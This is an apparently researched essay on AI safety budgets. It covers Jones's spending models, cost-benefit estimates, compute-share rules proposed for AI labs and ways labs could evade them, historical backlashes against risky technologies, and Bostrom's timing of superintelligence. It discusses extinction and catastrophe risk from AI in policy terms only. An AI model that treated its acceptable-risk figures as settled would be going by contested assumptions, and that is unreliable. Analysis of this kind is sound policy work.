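Here *e* is the percentage fall in risk from 1 percent more spending, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. At $10 million per life and $56,000 of consumption a year, *v* is about 180. With a 1 percent risk and a cautious guess of 0.01 for *e*, the answer is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

For a fuller answer, Jones has to say how well safety spending works at every level. The model does this with two numbers:

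remaining risk = *R* × [1 − *f* + *f* × (1 − *k*)^*Y*]

*R* is the risk without any safety spending, *f* is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, *k* is the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate, and *Y* is total spending, measured in years of GDP. Jones sets both *f* and *k* at 50 percent. The best budget is then 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

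| Change to the main scenario | Best budget in Jones's results (share of GDP each year) | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None (1% risk, half removable, a year's GDP removes half of that) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money could remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| Money could remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
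| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5% | 0.57% |

The model multiplies perceived risk by the share of that risk that spending could remove, so the two matter equally. Someone who puts the risk at 2 percent and thinks spending could remove a quarter of it should spend as much as someone who puts it at 1 percent and thinks spending could remove half.

The best budget is largest when spending is moderately effective at reducing risk. Weak spending achieves too little to justify a large budget, and when spending is very effective, society needs less of it. A higher perceived risk never lowers the best budget in this model, but it doesn't always raise it. If the risk is very small, such as 0.1 percent, the best budget is zero, and it may stay at zero if the risk is slightly higher. At the risks in the table, the budget grows more slowly than the risk. Doubling the risk from 1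 to 2 percent raises the budget by about half.

Nobody knows the right values for these inputs, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with random ones. The risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the share of it that spending could remove from 0 to 100 percent, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the simulations, but zero in a third of them, either because the risk was tiny or because spending did little to reduce it. When Jones raised the maximum risk to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent.

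Counting future generations raises the figures further. In one version, people also care about a future population the size of today's. Each of those lives counts double, because a newborn has more years ahead than a typical adult. This triples the value of survival and raises the best budget in the main scenario from 15.8 to 29.5 percent. The average across simulations rises from 8.1 to 18.4 percent, and the share in which no spending is best falls from a third to 15 percent.

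### Why the headline figures look too high

The 15.8 percent budget is hard to reconcile with Jones's own valuation of the risk, because it would cost a selfish person about four times what the risk reduction is worth to them. Ten years of that spending would cost about 1.6 years of GDP. Jones values removing the whole 1 percent risk at 1.2 years of GDP, and the budget would remove only a third of that risk, which is worth about 0.4 years of GDP.

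The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft. The model uses ten years of spending to calculate how far the risk falls, but only one year to calculate what people give up. The simpler 1.8 percent estimate has a similar problem because it is a share of one year's income, not of every year's.

If all ten years of cost count, the budgets in the table are right for risks ten times as high. A society facing a 5 percent risk should spend 8.3 percent of GDP a year, and one facing a 10 percent risk should spend 15.8 percent. But at a 1 percent risk, the first dollar would buy only about 42 cents' worth of safety, so a purely selfish society would spend nothing. Under Jones's other assumptions, it would start to spend once the risk passed about 2.4 percent. If people also cared about one future generation, a 1 percent risk would justify spending between 2 and 3 percent of GDP.

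The correction makes perceived risk matter more. Jones's conclusion still holds if the median AI researcher's answer of 5 or 10 percent in the survey by Grace and colleagues is roughly right. Someone who thinks the risk is 1 percent needs another reason to spend on safety.

The model is probably too pessimistic about small budgets. In the model, the trillionth dollar is about 98 percent as effective as the first. Real safety funders would presumably pay for the most promising projects first, so the first few billion dollars should do much more good than the model predicts.

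Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similarly large number with a different model. They find that even at a 1 percent risk, near the bottom of the range that AI experts give, society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of its consumption every year to avoid extinction. But they assume that the payment eliminates the risk. Like Jones's $100,000, their figure is the most that complete safety would be worth, so it can't serve as a budget for research that might fail.

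### The case without future generations

Many arguments for preventing extinction appeal to the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Longtermists, who are particularly concerned with humanity's long-term future, often argue that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if those people never existed.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that democratic governments can't base policy on this premise, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, and voters wouldn't accept them. Shulman and Thornley think ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which US agencies already use for transport and environmental rules, is enough to show that governments spend too little on preventing catastrophes.

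They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume it would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then has four steps:

1. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so each American would have at least a five in nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe.
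2. Cutting its probability by 0.1 points therefore saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, the low end of the range that the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. The benefit may come as late as the end of the decade, so they discount it by 7 percent a year, which leaves $646 billion.

That is well above the cost. About 80 percent of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost.

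The weak point is the assumed fall in risk, which is small but still a judgment. They defend it by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours, and claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe within the decade in at least one in 1,000 of them.

Most of the money in the package is for preventing pandemics, and Shulman and Thornley allow at most $10 billion over the decade for AI safety and governance. Their argument supports buying the whole package, but is little help in deciding how large the AI part should be.

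Concern for people in other countries would justify spending more on AI safety. An extension of Jones's model lets people divide their income between their own consumption, foreign aid and AI safety. Aid budgets roughly indicate how much a country will pay to save strangers' lives. Preventing extinction would save about eight billion strangers, so to be consistent, a country should give their lives the same weight. This raises the simple 1.8 percent estimate to about 4 percent. The doubling is more informative than the 4 percent figure, which has the same problem with units as the simple estimate. Aid is also an imperfect measure of altruism, because governments give it for other reasons too.

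Governments have spent much less on another extinction risk, asteroid strikes, than these methods would justify. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, looks at American efforts to prevent them. In 2022 NASA ran a test in which it deflected an asteroid that posed no threat but was large enough to destroy a city. Chevalier guesses that the programme halved the risk from such asteroids, at a total cost of no more than $3 billion. That spending makes sense if the government values an American life at about $0.75 million, a tenth of the comparable figure in Jones's model.

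Voter opposition doesn't seem to be what limits spending on asteroid defence, since only 9 percent of Americans in a 2023 survey thought NASA shouldn't work on it. Chevalier suggests that people may value preventing extinction less than the sum of the individual lives at stake, or may not understand very small probabilities well enough to push for more spending. Countries can also rely on others to pay. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States on asteroid defence, and the rest of the world spends almost nothing. Chevalier expects this problem to be harder to solve for AI, because a country that doesn't restrain itself can also profit from developing AI faster.

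### Guesses about the risk

One objection to all these calculations is that nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe. Lashkari warns that overconfidence, the availability heuristic and the framing of the questions may distort the expert surveys.

Jones replies that the case for spending doesn't depend on a high estimate of the risk. He told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that a 1 percent risk is enough to justify "economically large and meaningful" action. After the correction for units, this is less convincing for a selfish society that faces a 1 percent risk, but uncertainty is still not a reason to treat the risk as zero. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10 percent or zero should plan for 5 percent.

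Lashkari also raises the possibility of ambiguity aversion, in which people who can't settle on a probability choose the action with the best worst case. This could lead them to spend more on safety if the worst case they consider is a high risk, or to keep the money if it is that safety research doesn't work.

### What the money would buy

There is even less evidence on how much spending reduces the risk. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk, but this figure is a placeholder, and no experiment could test it.

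It is easier to ask how much a budget would have to reduce risk to break even. At Shulman and Thornley's cautious values, a 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk is worth $646 billion to the United States, so their $10 billion for AI would break even if it cut the chance of catastrophe by about 1.5 in 100,000. Jones told Gilson that the country should spend at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. Ten years of that would cost $3.1 trillion and break even only if it cut the risk by nearly half a percentage point. The smaller budget seems easy to justify even to someone sceptical about safety research, but the larger one requires confidence that the research works.

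The field also couldn't quickly absorb $310 billion a year. McAleese counted about 1,100 people working on AI safety in 2025, so that would be about $280 million a year for each person. Computing power could absorb more of the money than salaries, but $310 billion is nearly a third of what the world was on course to invest in AI chips and data centres in 2026.

Too much money might do harm. One commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten), a 2025 forum post about Jones's paper, worried that spending $100 billion a year could leave the world worse off than spending nothing. Many people who try to reduce the risk from AI already accuse each other of increasing it. This is a good argument against spending a huge sum at once, but a weaker one against a budget that starts small and grows as researchers learn which work helps.

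Safety spending can also take forms that don't require more researchers. Jones counts the economic activity that people gave up as spending on Covid, and a society could likewise spend on AI safety by accepting slower progress. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing the danger would affect AI development itself, so it is hard to separate how much to spend on safety from how fast to build AI. On this view, 1 percent of GDP could refer to lost output as well as to a research budget.

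### Comparison with global health

Another commenter on the same post pointed out that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, which is 1/2,000 of the $10 million Jones uses. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), the post's author, replied that Jones is addressing policymakers, who already use the $10 million figure to judge other policies.

The commenter's comparison mixes the most that a government would pay to save a life, $10 million, with what a charity needs to save one, $5,000. AI safety would match the charities' cost per life if $10 billion cut the chance of extinction by 0.025 percentage points, because that would prevent 2 million expected deaths among the world's eight billion people, at $5,000 each.

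Shulman and Thornley's package falls short of that standard. If $400 billion cuts the chance of 5 billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points, it costs about $80,000 per life saved. A cut of 0.5 percentage points would still cost $16,000 per life. At these prices, donors who care equally about everyone alive today and give no weight to future people should prefer global health while it still has cheaper opportunities. A government that spends millions of dollars to prevent one road death should still buy the package.

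### Target shares for AI developers

The calculations so far concern what a whole society should spend, while proposals for AI companies usually set safety's share of a budget. Gan notes that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. OpenAI had made a narrower pledge in 2023, to give safety work 20 percent of the compute it had secured.

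Gan also cites a rare disclosure by Anthropic that it used about 6 percent of its research compute for safety in one week of 2026. That week may not be typical, but a one-third share would be more than five times as large.

A fixed share is easier to check than an estimate of extinction risk, but it doesn't change with the size of the danger. A developer would have to spend a third of its budget on safety whether the chance of catastrophe was 0.1 percent or 50 percent. A fixed share also doesn't limit how fast the developer moves, since a company could double both its safety and capability spending and still meet the target.

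AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published the week after the open letter of July 2026, proposes minimum shares of compute that would also limit the speed of AI development. A lab would have to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. The lab would keep earning revenue from its existing models but could improve them only slowly.

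To enforce this, a regulator would have to tell safety research from capability research, and much of the work is both. The AI Futures Project proposes making labs publish the code and results from their safety compute. A lab that used the compute for capability research would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor. Auditors would only have to check that the lab had published the work.

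Publication could also make the research less useful, because a lab might keep its best models and methods out of its safety experiments to avoid revealing them. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a minimum of about 5 percent, low enough that it wouldn't matter if labs spent all of it on capabilities, and raise it to 25 percent once the rule seemed to work. Labs could also cheat on the customer share, for example by having an outside company generate training data with their models and then buying the data back, which the proposal would ban.

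The AI Futures Project sees fixed shares as second best, because they slow progress most in the early stages, when extra time is less valuable. It would prefer a limit on risk, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, with independent assessors estimating the risk. This would tie a company's safety effort directly to perceived risk, but the assessors would have to resist pressure from companies that want a low estimate.

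IFP, a think tank, proposes a rule that would take effect only once automated AI research crossed a danger threshold. Companies would then have incentives to move resources from the risky research into safety or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. The rule avoids paying for safety before the danger appears, but it depends on someone noticing in time that a lab has crossed the threshold.

### Whether customers or capability research should give up the compute

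If a lab's total compute is fixed, extra compute for safety has to come from the share for customers or the share for capability research. Gan's model of how a lab divides its compute compares these two sources. It starts from the same split as before (50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers) and the same 75 percent chance of catastrophe during the takeoff.

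A given amount of compute adds the same amount of safety research whether it is taken from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces their service now but doesn't delay new models. Taking it from capability research does delay them, which gives safety researchers more time to learn before each increase in danger, so the same compute reduces risk by 25 percent more. But customers then have to wait for better models, and for the compute that capability research will release when the takeoff ends.

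Where the compute for extra safety work should come from depends on how much of that released compute customers could use. If they could use more than 63.5 percent of the lab's total after the takeoff, delay would lose a lot of value, and the compute should come from customers. If they could use less, some should also come from capability research.

Gan then fixes the services that customers can lose and looks for the safest way to divide the compute:

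| Policy | Services customers lose | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No change | None | 75% |
| Safety gets a steady 14.8% of compute, all from customers | 11.5% | 58% |
| Safety gets more compute early, all from customers | 11.5% | 51% |
| Safety gets more compute early, some from capability research | 11.5% | 50–51% |
| Safety gets more compute early, all from customers | 34.5% | 36% |
| Safety gets more compute early, some from capability research | 34.5% | 28–34% |

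The losses are a share of the services customers would otherwise get during the takeoff, and 11.5 percent is about two months of those services. The ranges depend on how much of the released compute customers can use.

The timing of safety spending makes a surprisingly large difference. The better plans start with more than a third of compute in safety and cut that to 5 percent by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. Safety knowledge gained early protects against all later danger, and customers lose less when compute is diverted to safety early on, because the lab has fewer chips and weaker models then.

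If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the early plan that takes compute from customers lowers it to 14 percent. This lower starting risk doesn't change where the compute should come from, although in Jones's model perceived risk does determine how much to spend.

How a lab already divides its compute between capability research and customers matters more. Once capability research takes more than 64 percent, slowing it is the cheaper way to free compute for safety, however much compute customers can use. Anthropic's accounts imply that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, up from at least 62 percent in 2025. If all of that 73 percent was capability research, Anthropic should take extra safety compute from there. But the figure includes free users and the company's internal use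 of its models, so the research share could still be below 64 percent.

These results depend on how much safety researchers learn from extra compute, which Gan has to assume. In the model, half of what they learn requires no dedicated compute, and the other half has diminishing returns to compute, so doubling safety's share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Gan sets the overall productivity of safety research to match the AI Futures Project's judgment that careful regulation could cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. If safety research were less than about a sixth that productive, taking the compute from capability research would reduce risk less than taking it from customers, because slowing capability research would leave the lab exposed to dangerous models for longer while it learned little.

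Gan's best plans conflict with the AI Futures Project's advice on timing. Gan would give safety its largest share at the start of the takeoff, while the AI Futures Project would start at 5 percent and increase the share once regulators had seen how labs respond. A regulator could follow both by running the 5 percent trial before the takeoff begins, but Congress would have to pass the rule while many people still thought the danger was remote.

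## Whether neglecting risk forfeits a technology's benefits

Calculations of how much to spend on AI safety mostly count the lives it would save. Safety spending may also protect AI's benefits, such as new medicines and higher incomes, because a bad enough failure could take them away. If so, even someone who cares only about those benefits should want to pay for safety.

### The argument

Set out in premises, the argument is short:

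1. People get a technology's benefits only for as long as they use it.
2. A severe failure can end or restrict that use.
3. Neglecting the risk makes a severe failure more likely.
4. Therefore, safety spending protects the technology's benefits.

Suppose AI were worth $1 trillion a year, and an accident led governments to halve its use for ten years. The world would lose $5 trillion in benefits. A safety programme that cut the chance of such an accident by one percentage point would be worth $50 billion, not counting the harm to any victims.

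Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. A failure could deprive people of the benefits in three ways. A catastrophe could kill the people who would have enjoyed them. A smaller accident could cause a backlash that leads governments to restrict the technology. Or people could stop trusting the technology and decline to use it, even if it stays legal.

A catastrophe causes damage regardless of what people believed beforehand, but backlash and mistrust depend on perceived risk. A minor accident that people dread can cause a bigger backlash than a serious one that nobody notices. A company that fears a backlash can therefore make its product safer or just make it look safer, which is often cheaper.

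The conclusion also depends on the premise that the safety measure protects more benefits than it sacrifices. For example, delaying AI by ten years to avoid a small chance of a ten-year ban would make no sense.

### Airships after the Hindenburg

Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, has applied the argument to AI. In February 2026 he gave the Royal Society lecture *This is not the AI we were promised* (2026). RNZ (2026) reports his warning that intense commercial pressure could lead to a major AI disaster and derail the industry. He told the *Guardian* that the Hindenburg disaster had destroyed interest in airships and that a disaster could do the same to AI. His examples included a deadly software update for self-driving cars and an AI-powered hack that grounds airlines.

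The Hindenburg was a German passenger airship filled with hydrogen, which burns very easily. It caught fire while landing in New Jersey in May 1937, and 36 people died. Newsreel cameras filmed the fire, and commercial airship travel ended almost at once.

But airships were already in decline. Britain had given up on them after its R101 crashed in 1930, killing 48 people. The US Navy's Akron crashed in 1933, killing 73, and its Macon crashed two years later. Aeroplanes were also catching up. The Hindenburg flew at about 80 miles an hour and took two or three days to cross the Atlantic, while the new DC-3 airliner flew at about 200 miles an hour, though it couldn't fly nearly as far. Pan American began carrying passengers across the Pacific by flying boat in 1936 and across the Atlantic in 1939.

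Without the Hindenburg fire, airships would probably have lasted a few more years on the Atlantic route. Germany had nearly finished a sister ship and wanted to fill it with helium, which doesn't burn. The United States controlled almost the whole supply and refused to sell any after Germany annexed Austria in 1938.

The Hindenburg disaster is weak evidence that one accident can end an otherwise viable technology. Aeroplanes had many fatal crashes in the 1930s as well, but people kept building them because they were getting faster and cheaper. The disaster is also a poor example of forfeited benefits, because travellers soon had something better than airships. When people abandon a technology, they lose its advantage over the next best option, and for airships that advantage was small.

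### US reactors after Three Mile Island

Nuclear power is a more serious test, because for decades the main alternative was burning coal and gas, which kills people through air pollution. According to the popular account, the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979 ended the construction of new reactors in the United States. Whether the accident stopped the industry's growth is a separate question from the safety reforms that followed.

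Reactor orders had collapsed years before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. American utilities ordered 42 reactors in 1973 and 28 in 1974, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*. Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten* reports that they ordered only two in 1978. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, point out that utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. About 40 percent of all the reactors they ever cancelled were cancelled before 1979.

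Koomey and Hultman put more weight on economics than on the accident at Three Mile Island. Electricity demand grew by about 7 percent a year until the 1973 oil crisis and by about 3 percent a year afterward. Utilities normally keep 15 to 20 percent more capacity than they need at peak times, but by 1975 they had 35 percent more. Interest rates reached about 20 percent around 1980, a heavy burden for utilities that had to borrow billions of dollars and wait a decade for the first sale. France, Germany and Britain also had rising costs and delays, without a similar accident.

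The industry had also grown too fast to learn from its mistakes. The Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) notes that utilities had ordered 70 gigawatts of reactors, roughly 70 large ones, before the first full-scale plants of the main designs came online. The utilities didn't yet know what the plants would cost to build and run.

Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, put much more of the blame on the accident. They emphasise that utilities cancelled 32 reactors during construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before the accident. Abandoning a half-built reactor is a much more drastic step than cancelling an order. Using synthetic control, which combines data from other countries to approximate the United States without the accident, they estimate that the country would have had about 200 more reactors.

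That estimate is probably too high. A reactor took about seven years to build in 1970 and about 12 by the end of the decade, so a collapse in orders in 1974 would not fully show up in the number of working reactors until the mid-1980s. Anyone comparing reactor numbers could easily blame the accident for a slump that began five years earlier. Poberejsky and Gex also estimate that without the accident, reactors would be about three times as powerful and nuclear power would supply 94 percent of US electricity, which seems far-fetched.

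The accident clearly did some damage. The Wilson Quarterly's *Atomic Energy 1945-1985* reports that just before it, 53 percent of Americans polled approved of building more nuclear plants and 29 percent opposed it. Afterwards, opponents became a majority for the first time. Koomey and Hultman accept that new safety rules raised costs and delayed some reactors under construction. But orders would probably have stayed very low for years even without the accident.

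### Chernobyl and the cost of a backlash

The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 is better evidence that a backlash can restrict a technology. A referendum the next year led Italy to phase out its existing nuclear plants and ban new ones. A slump in orders can't explain the closure of working plants. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that Chernobyl "fundamentally delegitimized nuclear energy as a political option" in Italy.

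Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, find that the growth of nuclear power dropped sharply and permanently after Chernobyl, mostly in democracies. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a summary of an early draft, gives their estimate that the world has 389 fewer plants as a result. They calculate that the extra air pollution has caused the loss of 318 million years of life, though they warn readers not to take the number literally.

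The estimate of 389 plants may have the same flaw as the one for Three Mile Island. In the United States, at least, the last reactors from the early-1970s boom were due to be finished around the time of Chernobyl, so some of the drop would have happened without the accident.

Makarin and colleagues also found that nuclear power's rivals helped turn the fear into policy. After Chernobyl, members of Congress who got more money from fossil fuel companies became more likely to vote against nuclear power. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions spoke against nuclear power more often, but didn't speak more about other safety issues.

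The backlash may have made nuclear power less safe in some ways. Countries that stopped building new reactors kept their old ones running past planned retirement dates, and Makarin and colleagues show that these older plants have more accidents. But there are also fewer reactors that could melt down, so the overall effect on safety is unclear.

Nuclear power is now recovering around the world, 40 years after the Chernobyl disaster (Leicester, Corbet and Bonaparte, 2026, *More countries are turning to nuclear power*). If AI could cure major diseases, even a few years' delay would matter a great deal to people who have them now.

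### Gene therapy after Jesse Gelsinger

Gene therapy treats disease by giving a patient's cells a working copy of a faulty gene, often carried by a modified virus. In September 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger volunteered for a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He had a rare liver disorder that diet and drugs kept mostly under control, and the trial was meant to test safety, not to cure him. The virus set off a massive immune reaction, and he died four days later.

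This case supports the premise about neglect better than the others. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that the researchers had not properly reported serious side effects in earlier volunteers. The consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after receiving a similar treatment. The lead scientist, James Wilson, also held shares in a company that could profit from the research.

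The FDA halted the university's gene therapy trials, and investors lost interest in the field. A few years later, several children in a French trial developed leukaemia from a gene therapy that had otherwise worked well, and regulators paused more trials.

The field recovered. Europe approved its first gene therapy in 2012, and the United States approved one for an inherited form of blindness in 2017. Many of the new treatments use a different type of virus that provokes a milder immune response, and Wilson's own laboratory discovered some of the most useful versions. One of these versions carries a treatment for spinal muscular atrophy, a disease whose severe form used to kill most affected babies before age two.

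It is hard to say how long the backlash delayed the field. Some delay was unavoidable because the early viruses were dangerous and researchers needed time to find better ones. But there was no good substitute for what the field promised, so scientists and patients had a reason to return to it.

| Technology | Condition before the accident | Next best option | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
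| Airships | Several fatal crashes, aeroplanes catching up | Aeroplanes | Passenger service ended for good |
| US reactors | Orders already down by about 95 percent | Coal and gas | Almost no new orders for decades, though utilities finished many reactors already under construction |
| Gene therapy | Early trials, high hopes | Often none | Setback, then approvals from 2012 |

In these cases, accidents did lasting damage to technologies that were already struggling, while a technology with strong prospects recovered. AI looks more like gene therapy, since demand for it is growing quickly and the security incidents of 2026 did not visibly reduce capability spending. That makes a permanent backlash less likely, though three cases are very few, and none of these accidents was nearly as bad as the catastrophes AI researchers worry about.

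### The cost of caution

Caution can also forfeit benefits. Roughly 62 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent most of those deaths, tens of millions more people would die for every year it was delayed. The nuclear case also supports this argument, because Makarin and colleagues estimate that most of the lost years of life came from people avoiding nuclear power, not from the accident.

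Economists have tried to work out how much risk the benefits of AI would justify. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which preceded his work on safety budgets, Charles Jones modeled how long a society should use an AI that makes people richer but might kill everyone.

Suppose each year of using the AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1 percent chance of losing something worth six years' consumption costs 6 percent of a year's consumption. The gain is 10 percent, so the gamble is worth taking. In general, society should keep using the AI as long as

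*δ* × *v* < *g*

where *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, *v* is the value of a year of life in years of consumption, and *g* is the yearly growth that the AI provides. With a 2 percent chance of extinction, the cost is 12 percent and society should never start.

As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to live for and each extra dollar does less for them. With a 1 percent yearly risk, society should stop when *v* reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on *γ* (gamma), which measures how fast the value of extra income falls. If *γ* is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, while if it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last.

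How long society should use the AI depends heavily on *γ*. With *γ* at 1, society should use it for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accept a one in three chance of extinction. With *γ* at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer, at a total extinction risk of 4 percent. With *γ* at 3, it should stop after less than two and a half years.

### How longer lives change the answer

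Jones's second model treats AI as a single gamble. Society either never uses it or accepts a one-off chance of extinction, after which the AI is safe. Without AI, incomes grow by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. Jones then calculates the highest chance of extinction worth accepting:

| How fast the value of extra income falls | 10% growth | Infinite income | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite income and half the death rate |
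|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (*γ* = 1.01) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| Faster (*γ* = 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| Faster still (*γ* = 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

With *γ* at 2, even infinite income would justify a risk of only 7.1 percent. If a year of life at today's income is worth six units of wellbeing, a year with infinite income is worth only seven. Someone who would otherwise stay at today's income should therefore accept up to a one in seven chance of death, or about 14 percent, in exchange for infinite income. But ordinary growth would eventually provide much of the extra unit anyway, which halves the figure to 7.1 percent.

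Longer lives can justify more risk than extra income can, because an extra year of life doesn't lose its value the way an extra dollar does. If AI halved the death rate, life expectancy in the model would double from 100 to 200 years, and the acceptable risk would rise from 4.9 to 29 percent.

The median AI researcher in the survey by Grace and colleagues put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5 percent. With *γ* at 2, this is almost exactly the highest risk that faster growth alone would justify. If AI also doubles lifespans, even the top of Amodei's 10 to 25 percent range is acceptable. So the decision can depend more on how much AI would improve medicine than on whose risk estimate is right.

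Jones finds that people who care more about future generations are more cautious if AI doesn't lengthen lives. With infinite income and *γ* at 2, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. But if AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent, because everyone born later would live longer too.

The 29 percent figure depends heavily on the assumption that society must either use AI now or never use it. If ordinary medicine would double lifespans within a century, AI would only bring that benefit forward, which would justify a much smaller risk. Jones also notes that society might do better to wait while researchers make AI safer. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to let society pause. A later correction to Houlden's code showed that pausing is the best choice in some cases.

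Safety spending can also be worthwhile when the acceptable risk is high. If AI's benefits justify up to a 29 percent chance of extinction, someone who faces a 20 percent chance should go ahead, but would gain a great deal by first cutting it to 10 percent. The more AI would improve life, the more it is worth spending to survive and enjoy it.

### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to draw attention to the dangers of superintelligence, argues against long delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He considers only people alive today and leaves future generations for later work.

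The simplest version of his argument assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would live another 1,400 years on average. Launching it would raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent, since a 3 percent chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected value of about 40 years. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable chance would be 33 percent.

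Most people don't think they have to choose between launching immediately and never launching. Bostrom therefore adds safety research that cuts the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while people keep dying of other causes. If future years count as much as present ones, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*s* + *m*₀)

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m*₁ is the rate afterwards and *s* is the speed of safety progress. Beyond that point, another year of waiting kills more people than it saves.

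Bostrom's delays are mostly short, but they depend on an assumption that exaggerates the cost of waiting. To get a life expectancy of 40 years, he has 2.5 percent of people die each year from the start. In reality, 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year, because most people are young or middle-aged and won't die for decades. Putting 0.8 percent into the same formula gives much longer delays when safety research is slow:

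| Risk at the start | Yearly cut in risk from safety research | Best delay at a 2.5% death rate (Bostrom) | Best delay at a 0.8% death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 10.8 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 19.5 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 5.6 years |

The true delays would be somewhat shorter than those in the last column because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age. Still, with a 20 percent risk and moderate safety progress, Bostrom's model seems to support waiting most of a decade rather than eight months.

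Several of Bostrom's refinements also change when superintelligence should be launched. If people care less about the distant future, they gain less from living for centuries and should usually wait longer. They should wait less if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer. People who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch, and Bostrom argues that a society that gives them priority should move faster.

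In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up once researchers can study the finished system. The risk falls by 70 percent a year for the first few months, by 25 percent a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. Bostrom therefore recommends moving quickly until superintelligence is ready and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth."

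The advice depends on someone being able to pause at the end. A lab with several competitors a few months behind might not be able to, and then it would have rushed to the most dangerous point and continued without stopping. Bostrom acknowledges that competition leaves a leading lab little room to pause on its own.

The largest objection is that Bostrom's analysis leaves out everyone who might be born later, whose lives extinction would also prevent. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom himself argued that reducing the risk of extinction could justify very long delays. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the new paper an argument for accelerationism, the view that AI development should speed up, and finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis isn't enough to support any particular policy.

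Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong. It could come too early and discredit later warnings, push research into secret military programmes, or turn into a permanent ban. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* suggests that a ban is more likely to become permanent if it comes from a political movement that stigmatises superintelligence than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. A serious accident is one of the most likely causes of such a movement. So someone who shares Bostrom's hopes for AI, and his fear of losing its benefits permanently, has a strong reason to spend money to prevent accidents.

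### Why one company might ignore a sound argument

Jones and Bostrom both ask what would be best for society as a whole. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model*, another extension of Jones's work, assumes that society can make a collective decision about AI but calls this assumption "a big if". In practice, individual companies make many of the decisions.

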